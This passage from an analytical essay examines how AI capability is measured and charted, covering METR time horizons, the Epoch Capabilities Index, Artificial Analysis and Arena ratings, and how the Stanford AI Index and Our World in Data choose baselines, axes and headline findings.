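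The most direct test of a horizon is to see how often agents finish real tasks of known length. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish such data, and Naam compared it with the benchmark, using 80% horizons. METR's suite could no longer measure the best models reliably, so Naam estimated their horizons from their scores on the composite Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate of 80% horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's internal figure | Ratio to Google's internal figure |
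|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the index, for matching models | 33 | 41 |
| Inferred from the index, for the best model on September 1, 2026 | 133 | 177 |
| *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario from 2025 | 111 | 114 |

Naam gives the inferred horizon for the best model as 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google gives internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

Naam's figure for OpenAI is believable, though 12 minutes sounds very short for agents that work on AI research. It fits another figure the company has published. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The company's data come from its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). A curve with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and a slope of 0.6, the slope used for Opus 4.6, has a 50% horizon of about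 two hours and predicts 44% success on three-hour tasks. The Google figure rests on Naam's reading of the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

A single horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had described an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, because an agent can complete some tasks that take days and still fail one in five that take 12 minutes, especially if only the long ones are well defined.

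In an addendum, Naam responds to the objections that the Epoch Capabilities Index might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the real tasks might be impossible.

The objection about the index is partly right, because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, that would have grown to roughly four and a half hours by September, a sixth of Naam's figure. Much of the 133-fold gap might therefore come from converting index scores into hours. But four and a half hours is still more than 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

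A lead by Anthropic could explain part of the gap between the best model anywhere and the agents inside OpenAI or Google. It does not explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam matched the models when calculating them. Naam has little data on Anthropic, and blames the company for publishing less detail than OpenAI and for making METR redact the strongest evidence from its study of Anthropic.

Even a modest share of impossible tasks could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks researchers give an agent are impossible, the agent needs to pass 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, this shortens the measured 80% horizon from 71 minutes to about seven, while the 50% horizon falls only to 6.6 hours. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a tenfold gap at 80%, but not easily a 33-fold one.

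METR repairs or removes faulty tasks, so its task set is almost free of this problem. That is sensible for judging the model. But someone who delegates real work cannot remove the hopeless tasks in advance, and the lower success rate is the relevant one for them.

### What still holds

The growth trend on METR's kind of task has held up well under all these checks. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and 35 months later Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Those two figures alone imply a doubling time of about 4.6 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon was really 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest figure in the table of adjustments, the doubling time becomes 5.4 months. Cutting the horizon by more than half changes the rate only modestly because the total growth was so large.

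The exact hours are much less certain. A careful analyst could defend any estimate from about five hours to well over 12 for Opus 4.6, so a ranking of two models whose horizons differ by 30% means little. METR also warns that a horizon does not translate directly into time saved for people who work with AI. Calculating the time saved would require much richer data, such as screen recordings or logs from coding tools.

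Based on the companies' data, the gap between an eight-hour horizon and a day's work in a job appears larger than METR's warnings alone would suggest, and Naam argues that it is widening. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a separate growth rate for real work. If the difference persists, though, METR's doubling time will remain accurate for well-specified tasks but overstate how quickly AI is taking on other work.

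## Combining many test scores into one number

Models quickly outgrow other benchmarks as well as METR's tasks. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. A harder test lasts longer, but it can't separate weaker models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 is much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

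A single test could include both easy and hard questions, but then it would be less precise at each level of difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If they are all about equally difficult, the score of a model that answers half of them correctly has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Spreading them over ten levels of difficulty leaves 100 questions at each level, where the standard error is 5 points.

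Trackers combine many narrow tests. Epoch AI uses the results to estimate how hard each test is, while Artificial Analysis chooses a weight for each one. Arena mainly combines people's votes.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combined 41 benchmarks as of June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Each model has a capability C, which is its ECI score, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

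expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, but with estimated difficulty in place of human time. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
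| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating two models near its own difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the observed scores. It doesn't use release dates, developers' names or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

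Most models have been tested on only a few of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models that were tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the ones that weren't.

Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and each scored 50%. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the formula puts the third model 20 points above the easy test's difficulty and 20 points below the hard test's. The new model is therefore 40 points above the old one, although they never took the same test. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so linking two tests reliably requires several models that took both.

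The test scores alone don't determine the scale. The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two models therefore have no error bars, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

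The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have no meaning outside the index. Ho and colleagues used a different scale, fixed with the WinoGrande benchmark, on which GPT-5 scored about 2.6. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. When the ECI launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

New results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested, because they affect the estimated difficulty of the tests it took. When a reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* asked what would happen to the index once today's benchmarks saturate, Epoch AI replied that it planned to keep the same two reference scores as it added tests. This keeps the numbers in a familiar range, but the other models' scores can still change.

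Small differences in the ranking are uncertain. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, but their intervals overlap (159.3 to 165.8 and 159.0 to 164.9). To limit this uncertainty, Epoch AI gives a model an ECI only if it has at least four test scores between 10% and 90%.

Epoch AI's choice of tests affects the result even though nobody sets the weights by hand. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, because the method uses each benchmark's average score instead of answers to individual questions. They also suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which nearly every model had scored close to zero.

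### The Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average, like the country indices. In version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released on October 27, four fields have equal weight.

| Field | Components and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 hard subset 10% |
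| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The index's components vary a lot. AA-Briefcase simulates office projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. FrontierCode has 132 programming tasks, graded on whether the software's maintainer would accept the change. AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of the index for accurate answers and 5% for not making things up.

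When the new version launched, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one ahead of GPT-6 Astra. That lead is too small to mean much. The CritPt component has only 40 physics questions, so the 95% interval for Opus 5.5's score of 61% extends about 15 percentage points either way. At a weight of 10%, this adds about 1.5 points of uncertainty either way to the index. Part of that uncertainty cancels out when comparing two models that answered the same questions, but the other eight components have their own errors.

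A model's score also depends on how much work it does before answering. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its maximum effort setting and 35 at its lowest. The lower score was one point below that of Anthropic's lighter model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at maximum effort. Running Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting cost ten times as much per task as running it at its lowest.

When Artificial Analysis changes the version of its index, old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. An older model can get a score on the new version only if Artificial Analysis runs it on the new tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 "legacy" evaluations, compared with nine in the current index.

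The leader was three points ahead of the best open-weight model in version 4.3 and 12 points ahead in version 5, which shows how much a new version can change the results. The best open-weight model in version 5 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, though its developer had not yet released the weights. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a new component with a weight of 15%, Kimi scored 34% and the leader, Opus 5.5, scored 59%. That difference accounts for 3.75 of the 12 points. FrontierCode, also new, accounts for at least 2.7 more, since no open-weight model scored above 28% and Opus 5.5 scored 46%. But Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is in both versions.

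Joining the two versions into one line would make open-weight models appear to fall behind suddenly. The new tests may have revealed a real weakness that the old ones missed, but that does not mean the models got worse.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable while developers released major models. It then issued version 4.2 early because progress had been so fast, and dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated science test. Version 4.3 followed three days later, on September 7, according to the changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Progress Index alongside version 5, with a single continuous scale for comparisons over time.

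### From votes to Arena ratings

Arena's ratings turn votes between pairs of models into a scale like the one for chess players. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the expected share of votes for A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Arena rates AI models with the Bradley–Terry model, one of the paired-comparison methods that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* covers alongside item response theory. Arena finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, so not every pair of models has to be compared directly. Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should beat it 76% of the time.

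As in the ECI, the zero point of the ratings is arbitrary, so only differences matter. But unlike a difference in ECI, a difference in ratings has a direct meaning, because it predicts how often people will prefer one model's answers to another's.

Which company leads can depend on the index, because giving good answers on Arena is not the same as completing work. Benaich found Anthropic first on the Intelligence Index and Google first on Arena, and both rankings can be right. The Intelligence Index is more useful to a developer whose agent has to repair software, while Arena is more relevant to someone building a general chatbot.

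### What a 2.7% lead means

The 2026 AI Index claims in its highlights that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7%. The percentage comes from the Arena ratings in Chapter 2. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

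That percentage depends on where the scale starts. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the two models would score 503 and 464, and the lead would be 8.4%. If it added 1,000, the lead would be 1.6%. In all three cases the formula predicts that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

The expected win rates are easier to interpret than the percentages for the other gaps in the chapter, too.

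| Comparison in the AI Index | Gap in points | Gap as a percentage | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open weights, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Closed over open weights, August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| US over China, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| Closed over open weights, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
| US over China, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

Stanford HAI also gives the March 2026 gap between closed-weight and open-weight models as 3.3% in the chapter's highlights and 3.4% in its text. The first figure is the 49-point difference in ratings divided by the higher rating, and the second is the same difference divided by the lower one. The discrepancy is tiny, but it shows that the percentage has no natural definition.

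A 56% win rate supports the claim that the gap was small by March, at least as measured by Arena voters' preferences. The gap was also wider than a year earlier, when the two countries' best models were almost level. The win rate is much weaker evidence about difficult work, where two models can give equally pleasant answers even though only one is correct.

### Gaming, contamination and faulty questions

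Developers can raise their Arena ranking by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argue that this makes the rankings less reliable. They also found that some developers have better access to Arena's data than others, and that training on it improves performance on tests derived from Arena.

Choosing the highest-rated version would inflate its rating even if every version were equally good. Suppose a developer privately tests ten identical versions, and random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. In March 2026 the top four companies were only 22 points apart. New votes after release would remove most of this error if the private votes didn't count, but they wouldn't remove any advantage from tuning a model to voters'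 tastes.

In 2025, critics said that Meta had used specialised variants of Llama 4 to climb leaderboards and might have trained the model on benchmark questions, which Meta disputed.

Training on test questions, known as contamination, can raise a model's score on any public benchmark. Artificial Analysis has responded by basing 60% of its index on private questions or held-out answers. This makes cheating harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions.

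Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only their best results, so it also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards. It cannot fully correct for developers optimising their models for well-known benchmarks. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the ECI would understate the lead of closed models.

Mistakes in the tests also carry over into the combined score. Stanford HAI reports that up to 42% of questions are invalid on widely used benchmarks, with GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the worst, but these percentages may not apply to whole tests. The chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turn out to be faulty. On that reading, reviewers found 21 faulty questions among the 50 most suspicious in GSM8K.

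### Does the vertical axis mean anything?

Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. Claude models did better than the ECI predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that benchmark scores mostly reflect one general factor, plus a second that Burnham called "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Still, the ECI's predictions explained 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

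*General capability* raises a deeper objection to the shape of the graph. It argues that test scores don't show real amounts of ability, however carefully someone combines them. If one person gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, it would be absurd to call the first 50% better at mathematics. Running speed is different, because someone who takes twice as long to run 100 metres is about half as fast.

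According to the essay, the ECI's nearly straight line and METR's exponential curve are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. Suppose a model series gains ten ECI points a year and every five points double the time horizon. A horizon that starts at one hour then reaches four hours after a year and 16 after two. The yearly gain stays constant in ECI points but grows from three hours to 12 in time horizon, and neither axis is obviously the right one.

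Epoch AI agrees that the absolute slope means nothing, but holds that a change in slope still indicates faster or slower progress. This is right for a sudden change, because stretching the axis smoothly multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same amount, so their ratio stays the same. The argument is weaker for comparisons of average growth over two long periods, because the later models are on a different part of the scale, which the new axis may stretch more.

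### Using an index to measure acceleration

METR relied on a comparison of this kind when it assessed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff worked at the company from August to October 2026, and their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on November 5.

The main public measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

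METR compared growth in the AECI since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

| Calculation | Growth relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
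| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Growth 1.9 times as fast means that Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Given the confidence interval, chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But some reasonable analyses give only 1.1, which would be hard to distinguish from no acceleration.

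METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, in which case the lower figure could be the misleading one.

Including unreleased models can also change the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate, could explain the results from the public models alone. Adding Anthropic's internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in Mowshowitz's view, ruled that explanation out. Outsiders cannot check this because they have no access to those models.

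Ho and colleagues had already tested how well an index can detect acceleration. In moderately noisy simulated data, their method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. But it also detected an acceleration that wasn't there in an average of 38% of simulations. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to look for other evidence. METR's method was different, so the 38% doesn't apply directly to its result.

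METR compared recent growth with a baseline period that was already fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI scores began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around when METR's baseline begins. If both estimates are right and carry over between the two indices, Anthropic's models are now improving about 3.6 times as fast as frontier models did before April 2024.

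The index also can't show what caused an acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but thinks other factors influenced the initial increase in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* used four measures to look for acceleration and was similarly limited because few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models, especially outside programming and mathematics. METR also drew on interviews and internal data for its conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

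## Choosing what goes into a report or chart page

People who compile an annual report or a chart page use model counts and test scores that others have produced. They still choose which results to include, what to compare them with and which finding to put first. Stanford HAI makes these choices once a year for the AI Index, a single long report. Our World in Data makes them chart by chart and can change any page at any time.

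### Who compiles the AI Index

An 18-member steering committee leads the Index. Its co-chairs are Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International. Seven members list Stanford as an affiliation, and five list a company: Jack Clark (Anthropic), James Manyika (Google), Juan Carlos Niebles (Salesforce), Yoav Shoham (AI21 Labs) and Terah Lyons (JPMorgan Chase). Niebles and Shoham contributed to the technical performance chapter. Clark is not named as a contributor to any chapter.

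Stanford HAI (2026) announced six of the 18 members in January, less than three months before publication. Some of them work in fields covered by the edition's new chapters. Russ Altman, who applies AI to medicine, contributed to the first standalone chapter on medicine, and Vipin Kumar, who works on climate and ecosystems, contributed to the new chapter on science. The report's nine chapters fill more than 370 pages. The science chapter is the shortest, at 24 pages, and the economy chapter is the longest, at 60. Sha Sajadieh edits the report with a team of six, who used ChatGPT and Claude to help copy-edit drafts.

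Stanford HAI thanks seven organisations for data: Epoch AI, GitHub, LinkedIn, McKinsey, Lightcast (job advertisements), Quid (investment in companies) and Zeki (the careers of AI specialists). These suppliers also use their own definitions. Lightcast, for example, counts a job as an AI job if the advertisement mentions at least one of more than 300 skills, which include "Machine Learning" but also "Screen Reader" and "Interactive Kiosk".

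The AI Index report shows its supporting partners as logos. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), an outside summary, lists them as Google, OpenAI, Infosys, Quid, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation. The summary has at least one mistake, since it links another partner, Schmidt Sciences, to the medicine chapter instead of the science chapter. If its list is right, the Index ranks models made by two of its supporters, Google and OpenAI, and gets data from a third, Quid.

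The edition came out on April 13, 2026, but its data have no single cut-off date.

| Material | Date or period covered |
|---|---|
| McKinsey's survey of companies | June 25 to July 29, 2025 |
| Model downloads from Hugging Face | March 2022 to August 2025 |
| Investment in AI companies | To December 31, 2025 |
| Scores on MMMU and SWE-bench | February 2026 |
| Arena ratings | March 2026 |
| Search for AI papers in the natural sciences | March 20, 2026 |

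Some figures were therefore three weeks old at publication and others more than eight months old.

### How Our World in Data documents a chart

Our World in Data's AI charts cover subjects including patents, industrial robots and attendance at AI conferences. The site includes both new and old benchmarks. *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) uses Epoch AI's data, and *ImageNet* (Giattino and colleagues, 2023) covers an image-labelling test from the previous decade.

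Each chart page has notes on its source. For example, Our World in Data's *Share of companies using artificial intelligence technology* (2026) counts a company as a user if it has AI in at least one business function. According to the notes, "Greater China" includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, and between 1,363 and 1,843 companies answered the survey each year. The notes credit McKinsey "via AI Index", which shows that the numbers passed through Stanford. They also give the dates of the last update and the next expected one.

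Our World in Data uses a short label to show how much it has changed a chart's data. Most of its AI charts from the Index are labelled "minor processing". *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) is labelled "major processing", so its data may not exactly match Epoch AI's file. That page also offers a dated, archived copy to cite, since the live chart may change.

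According to Our World in Data, readers can usually download the data behind its charts as a ZIP file containing a spreadsheet, a description of the data and a README. Programmers can also fetch it automatically. The site lets anyone reuse and adapt its own work with credit, but other organisations' data remain under their original licences. Stanford HAI also publishes the Index's raw data and chart images, though the report's licence does not let people share adapted versions.

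A chart with good notes can still be out of date. The data in Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) end in 2023. The site last updated them in April 2024 and expects the next update on December 17, 2026.

Our World in Data's staff also renamed each test on that chart as an ability, according to the site's documentation of the data, *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024). GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, became "Math problem-solving", and HellaSwag, which asks for the likely continuation of a scene, became "Predictive reasoning". The labels help people who have never heard of the tests, but they make each result sound much broader than it is.

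### One chart and its human baselines

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) includes a similar chart from the AI Index, covering 11 benchmarks from 2012 to 2025. For each year, the Index team divides the best model's score by a human score on the same test, so 100% means the model equalled the human baseline. By 2025, most lines were at or above 100%.

The people whose scores set that 100% line vary from test to test. The first three tests in the table below are on the chart. Stanford HAI left off the last three, although the chapter gives human baselines for them too.

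| Benchmark | Best model | Human baseline | Model as share of baseline | Model's failures relative to humans' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.0% | 81.2%, expert validators | 115% | 0.4 times |
| MMMU (text and images) | 88.2% | 88.6%, best expert | Just under 100% | 1.0 times |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 66.3% | About 72%, computer science students | 92% | 1.2 times |
| Video-MMMU (learning from video) | 66.0% | 74.4%, human experts | 89% | 1.3 times |
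| GAIA (assistant tasks) | 74.5% | 92%, humans | 81% | 3.2 times |
| ClockBench (reading clocks) | 50.6% | 90.7%, humans | 56% | 5.3 times |

MMMU has an unusually demanding baseline, the best human expert. If the baseline were an expert who scored 80%, the same model would be at 110% of it. The choice of baseline affected how people read the previous edition's chart, where MMMU was the only one of eight tests on which AI was still behind. OpenAI's o1 had scored 78.2% on MMMU that year, so a baseline of 75% would have put AI ahead on all eight. Voronoi, a chart-sharing site, carried the conclusion that AI had surpassed humans in "almost every technical task", but eight benchmarks are a tiny sample of technical work.

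The baseline matters even more for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software. Stanford HAI puts the best model close to 100% of the human level, although the highest score in the chapter's leaderboard chart is 76.8%. The chapter does not state the human baseline, but these two figures imply that it is roughly 80%. Human programmers originally fixed all of these faults, so a baseline of 100% would also be defensible, and it would put the best model at 77%. The chapter's text describes performance as rising from about 60% to close to 100% without repeating that these are shares of a baseline, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that AI now repairs nearly every fault.

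Adding the three omitted tests would make AI look less uniformly superhuman. The chart also cannot include benchmarks that have no human baseline, such as FrontierMath's hardest tier, where the best model solved 31.3% of the problems.

Different arithmetic can change the impression without changing any scores. On GAIA, 81% of the human level sounds close, but the model fails more than three times as often as people do. Our World in Data's chart uses another scale, which sets human performance at 0 and the first AI result at −100:

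position = 100 × (score − human score) / (human score − first AI score)

Suppose the first model scored 70% on a test, people score 90% and the newest model scores 80%. On Stanford HAI's scale, the newest model is at 89% of the human level and seems close to it. On Our World in Data's scale, it is at −50, only halfway from the first model to the human level. The first scale counts points that even the earliest model could get, while the second depends heavily on which model was first.

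### Axes, start dates and the best model

A linear axis makes progress on any percentage score appear to slow near the top. If a model's score goes from 80% to 90% and then to 95%, its failure rate halves twice, but the line rises by ten points and then five. Plotting the failure rate on a logarithmic axis would make the two steps equal. That plot is more useful to someone who has to correct the model's mistakes, though when scores are near 100%, the remaining failures may mostly come from faulty questions.

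The range of a chart's axis also affects how large a gap looks. In one of the Index's Arena charts, the vertical scale runs from 1,440 to 1,520, and the 46 points between the first and fifteenth models take up more than half of it. On the scale of 1,000 to 1,500 used for another Arena chart, the same gap would take up about a tenth. By Arena's formula, a 46-point gap means people would prefer the first model to the fifteenth about 57% of the time.

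The choice of start date can make a trend look steep on very little evidence. In the Index's chart of MathArena, which tests models on new mathematics contests, the line starts at about 83% in November 2025 and ends at 97% in December. The test changes as new contests appear, so an easier contest could account for some of the rise.

Charts of the best model show whether any AI can do something, but they reveal less about the AI that a particular person uses. The best model on ClockBench read half of the clocks correctly, while the median among the 15 models charted was 14%. The best model also differs from test to test. On the human-baseline chart, Gemini 3.1 Pro set the latest MMMU score and Claude Opus 4.5 set the latest OSWorld score, so the lines together don't describe any single model that a person could use.

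### The sentence at the top

Few people read hundreds of pages, so choosing the headline findings may be the compilers' most influential decision. The 2026 report begins with 15 takeaways, and the first is that AI capability "is not plateauing". Stanford HAI's own summary, which Lynch published the same day, has 12 takeaways and begins with the electricity and water that AI consumes. Both openings fit the same data but would lead to quite different news stories.

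Shortening a finding can also change it. The first takeaway attributes over 90% of "notable frontier models" to industry, but the chapter's figure is for notable models, a much longer list than the frontier one.

Another takeaway is that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including 80% in the last year alone. This means that for every 100 people who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in the year before last and 11 in the last year. About half of the total fall therefore came in the last year, for which the data are weakest. Zeki relies on public career records, which people often update late. Until they do, it assumes they are still in their last known country, so it misses some recent moves. Zeki smooths the figures over 12 months, but this doesn't add the missing moves. The 80% drop could therefore shrink in later data.

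### What the charts leave out

Stanford HAI takes benchmark scores from leaderboards, public repositories and company publications, so models that developers keep private are usually missing. In the Index's Arena chart, Meta's line has been flat since early 2025. Stanford HAI attributes this to fewer competitive releases and notes that newer models could be on the way. The line therefore can't show whether Meta's research stalled. Unreleased models can also change estimates of progress, as they did in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

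Abandoned projects are harder still to track. Epoch AI requires reliable documents showing that a model exists, so a training run that a company quietly cancelled would not get an entry. Quid's investment data include companies that have gone out of business, so the Index can count the money invested in a failed company but not a model that the company never finished. The Index's introduction says that the picture is incomplete but doesn't mention unreleased models or abandoned projects.

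Languages other than English get uneven coverage. The main human-baseline chart has a line for English language understanding but none for any other language, and the chapter's text-search test uses the English version. The responsible AI chapter, however, cites benchmarks for more than a dozen languages, including Arabic, Cantonese, Hausa and Tibetan.

The data on workers cover some countries much better than others. LinkedIn's figures cover 48 countries and territories, but South Africa is the only one in Africa. Zeki's cover 21 countries, none of them in Africa, and leave out China. Lynch states that the United States has by far the most AI researchers and developers of any country. If that ranking uses Zeki's data, as the report's appendix suggests, it excludes China, the most obvious rival. Stanford HAI acknowledges some national gaps, such as Chinese state investment and the lack of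 comparable public data on driverless cars in Europe.

It also discloses that safety results are missing. Almost all the leading developers publish scores on capability tests, but their reporting on safety and fairness is patchy. Stanford HAI cites research by Reuel and colleagues that found developers' reports on bias and environmental impact are often sparse and becoming rarer. Outsiders can test a finished model for harmful answers, but only the developer can disclose its training data or the working conditions of the people who prepared it.

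Test scores are also a poor guide to how much people use AI. The Index reports that 88% of organisations use it, based on McKinsey's survey of 1,993 people. Of these people, 38% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, though far fewer than 38% of companies are that large. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of the world economy, which does not correct for company size. The same edition of the Index reports that AI agent use is still below 10% in nearly every business function.

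Figures for individuals are also hard to compare. One takeaway puts generative AI's adoption at 53% of the population, then ranks the United States 24th in the world at 28.3%. A world average of 53% is hard to reconcile with that ranking, so the two figures probably come from different surveys or definitions. Our World in Data uses Microsoft's estimates in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (Mathieu, Giattino and colleagues, 2023). According to its notes, some countries' values are filled in from their region, so readers cannot reproduce the world figure by averaging the countries.

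### Breadth, sponsors and delay

The AI Index can be criticized for collecting hundreds of facts without explaining how they fit together. Gil and Perrault write in their introduction that the data do not point in a single direction, and they invite readers to "explore and decide for yourself". That is reasonable for a reference work, and a stronger thesis might tempt the editors to drop findings that don't fit it. But the takeaways already interpret the data. Calling the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed" is a judgement, and the Index would be more useful if it explained how small a gap has to be to count as closed.

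Support from AI companies raises a different concern. Stanford HAI promises "unbiased, rigorously vetted" data in its *AI Index* and describes the programme as independent, while noting that the institute relies on philanthropy. The report does include findings that its reported sponsors would not like, such as the secrecy surrounding the most capable models.

A more specific weakness is Stanford HAI's stated assumption that the scores companies report are accurate, which favours developers even if no sponsor interferes. The same chapter warns that some models do worse in independent tests, and it may contain an example. Its timeline of releases gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 at least 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but its leaderboard chart, which uses the same agent software for every model, gives 71.4%. Different software could explain the gap without any dishonesty, but a chart that mixes the two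 kinds of score will still favour companies that choose their own test conditions.

The Index responds to the criticism that it is late by saying that it looks for long-term patterns beneath the headlines. This works well for patents or investment, where a few months rarely change the picture, but less well for benchmarks. The chapter reports that no model had reached the human level on Video-MMMU, but that chart includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and omits GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which appear elsewhere in the chapter. Lynch nevertheless lists learning from video among the tasks where AI lags behind. Benchmarks can also become too easy soon after publication. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its own index for this reason less than five months after the Index came out.

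## Tracing charts back to their shared sources

The AI Index, the State of AI Report and Our World in Data publish different charts but take many of their numbers from the same few organisations. Two charts from different publishers can therefore be based on the same dataset. A reader can usually check this in a few minutes, starting with the small print under the chart.

### Following the source line

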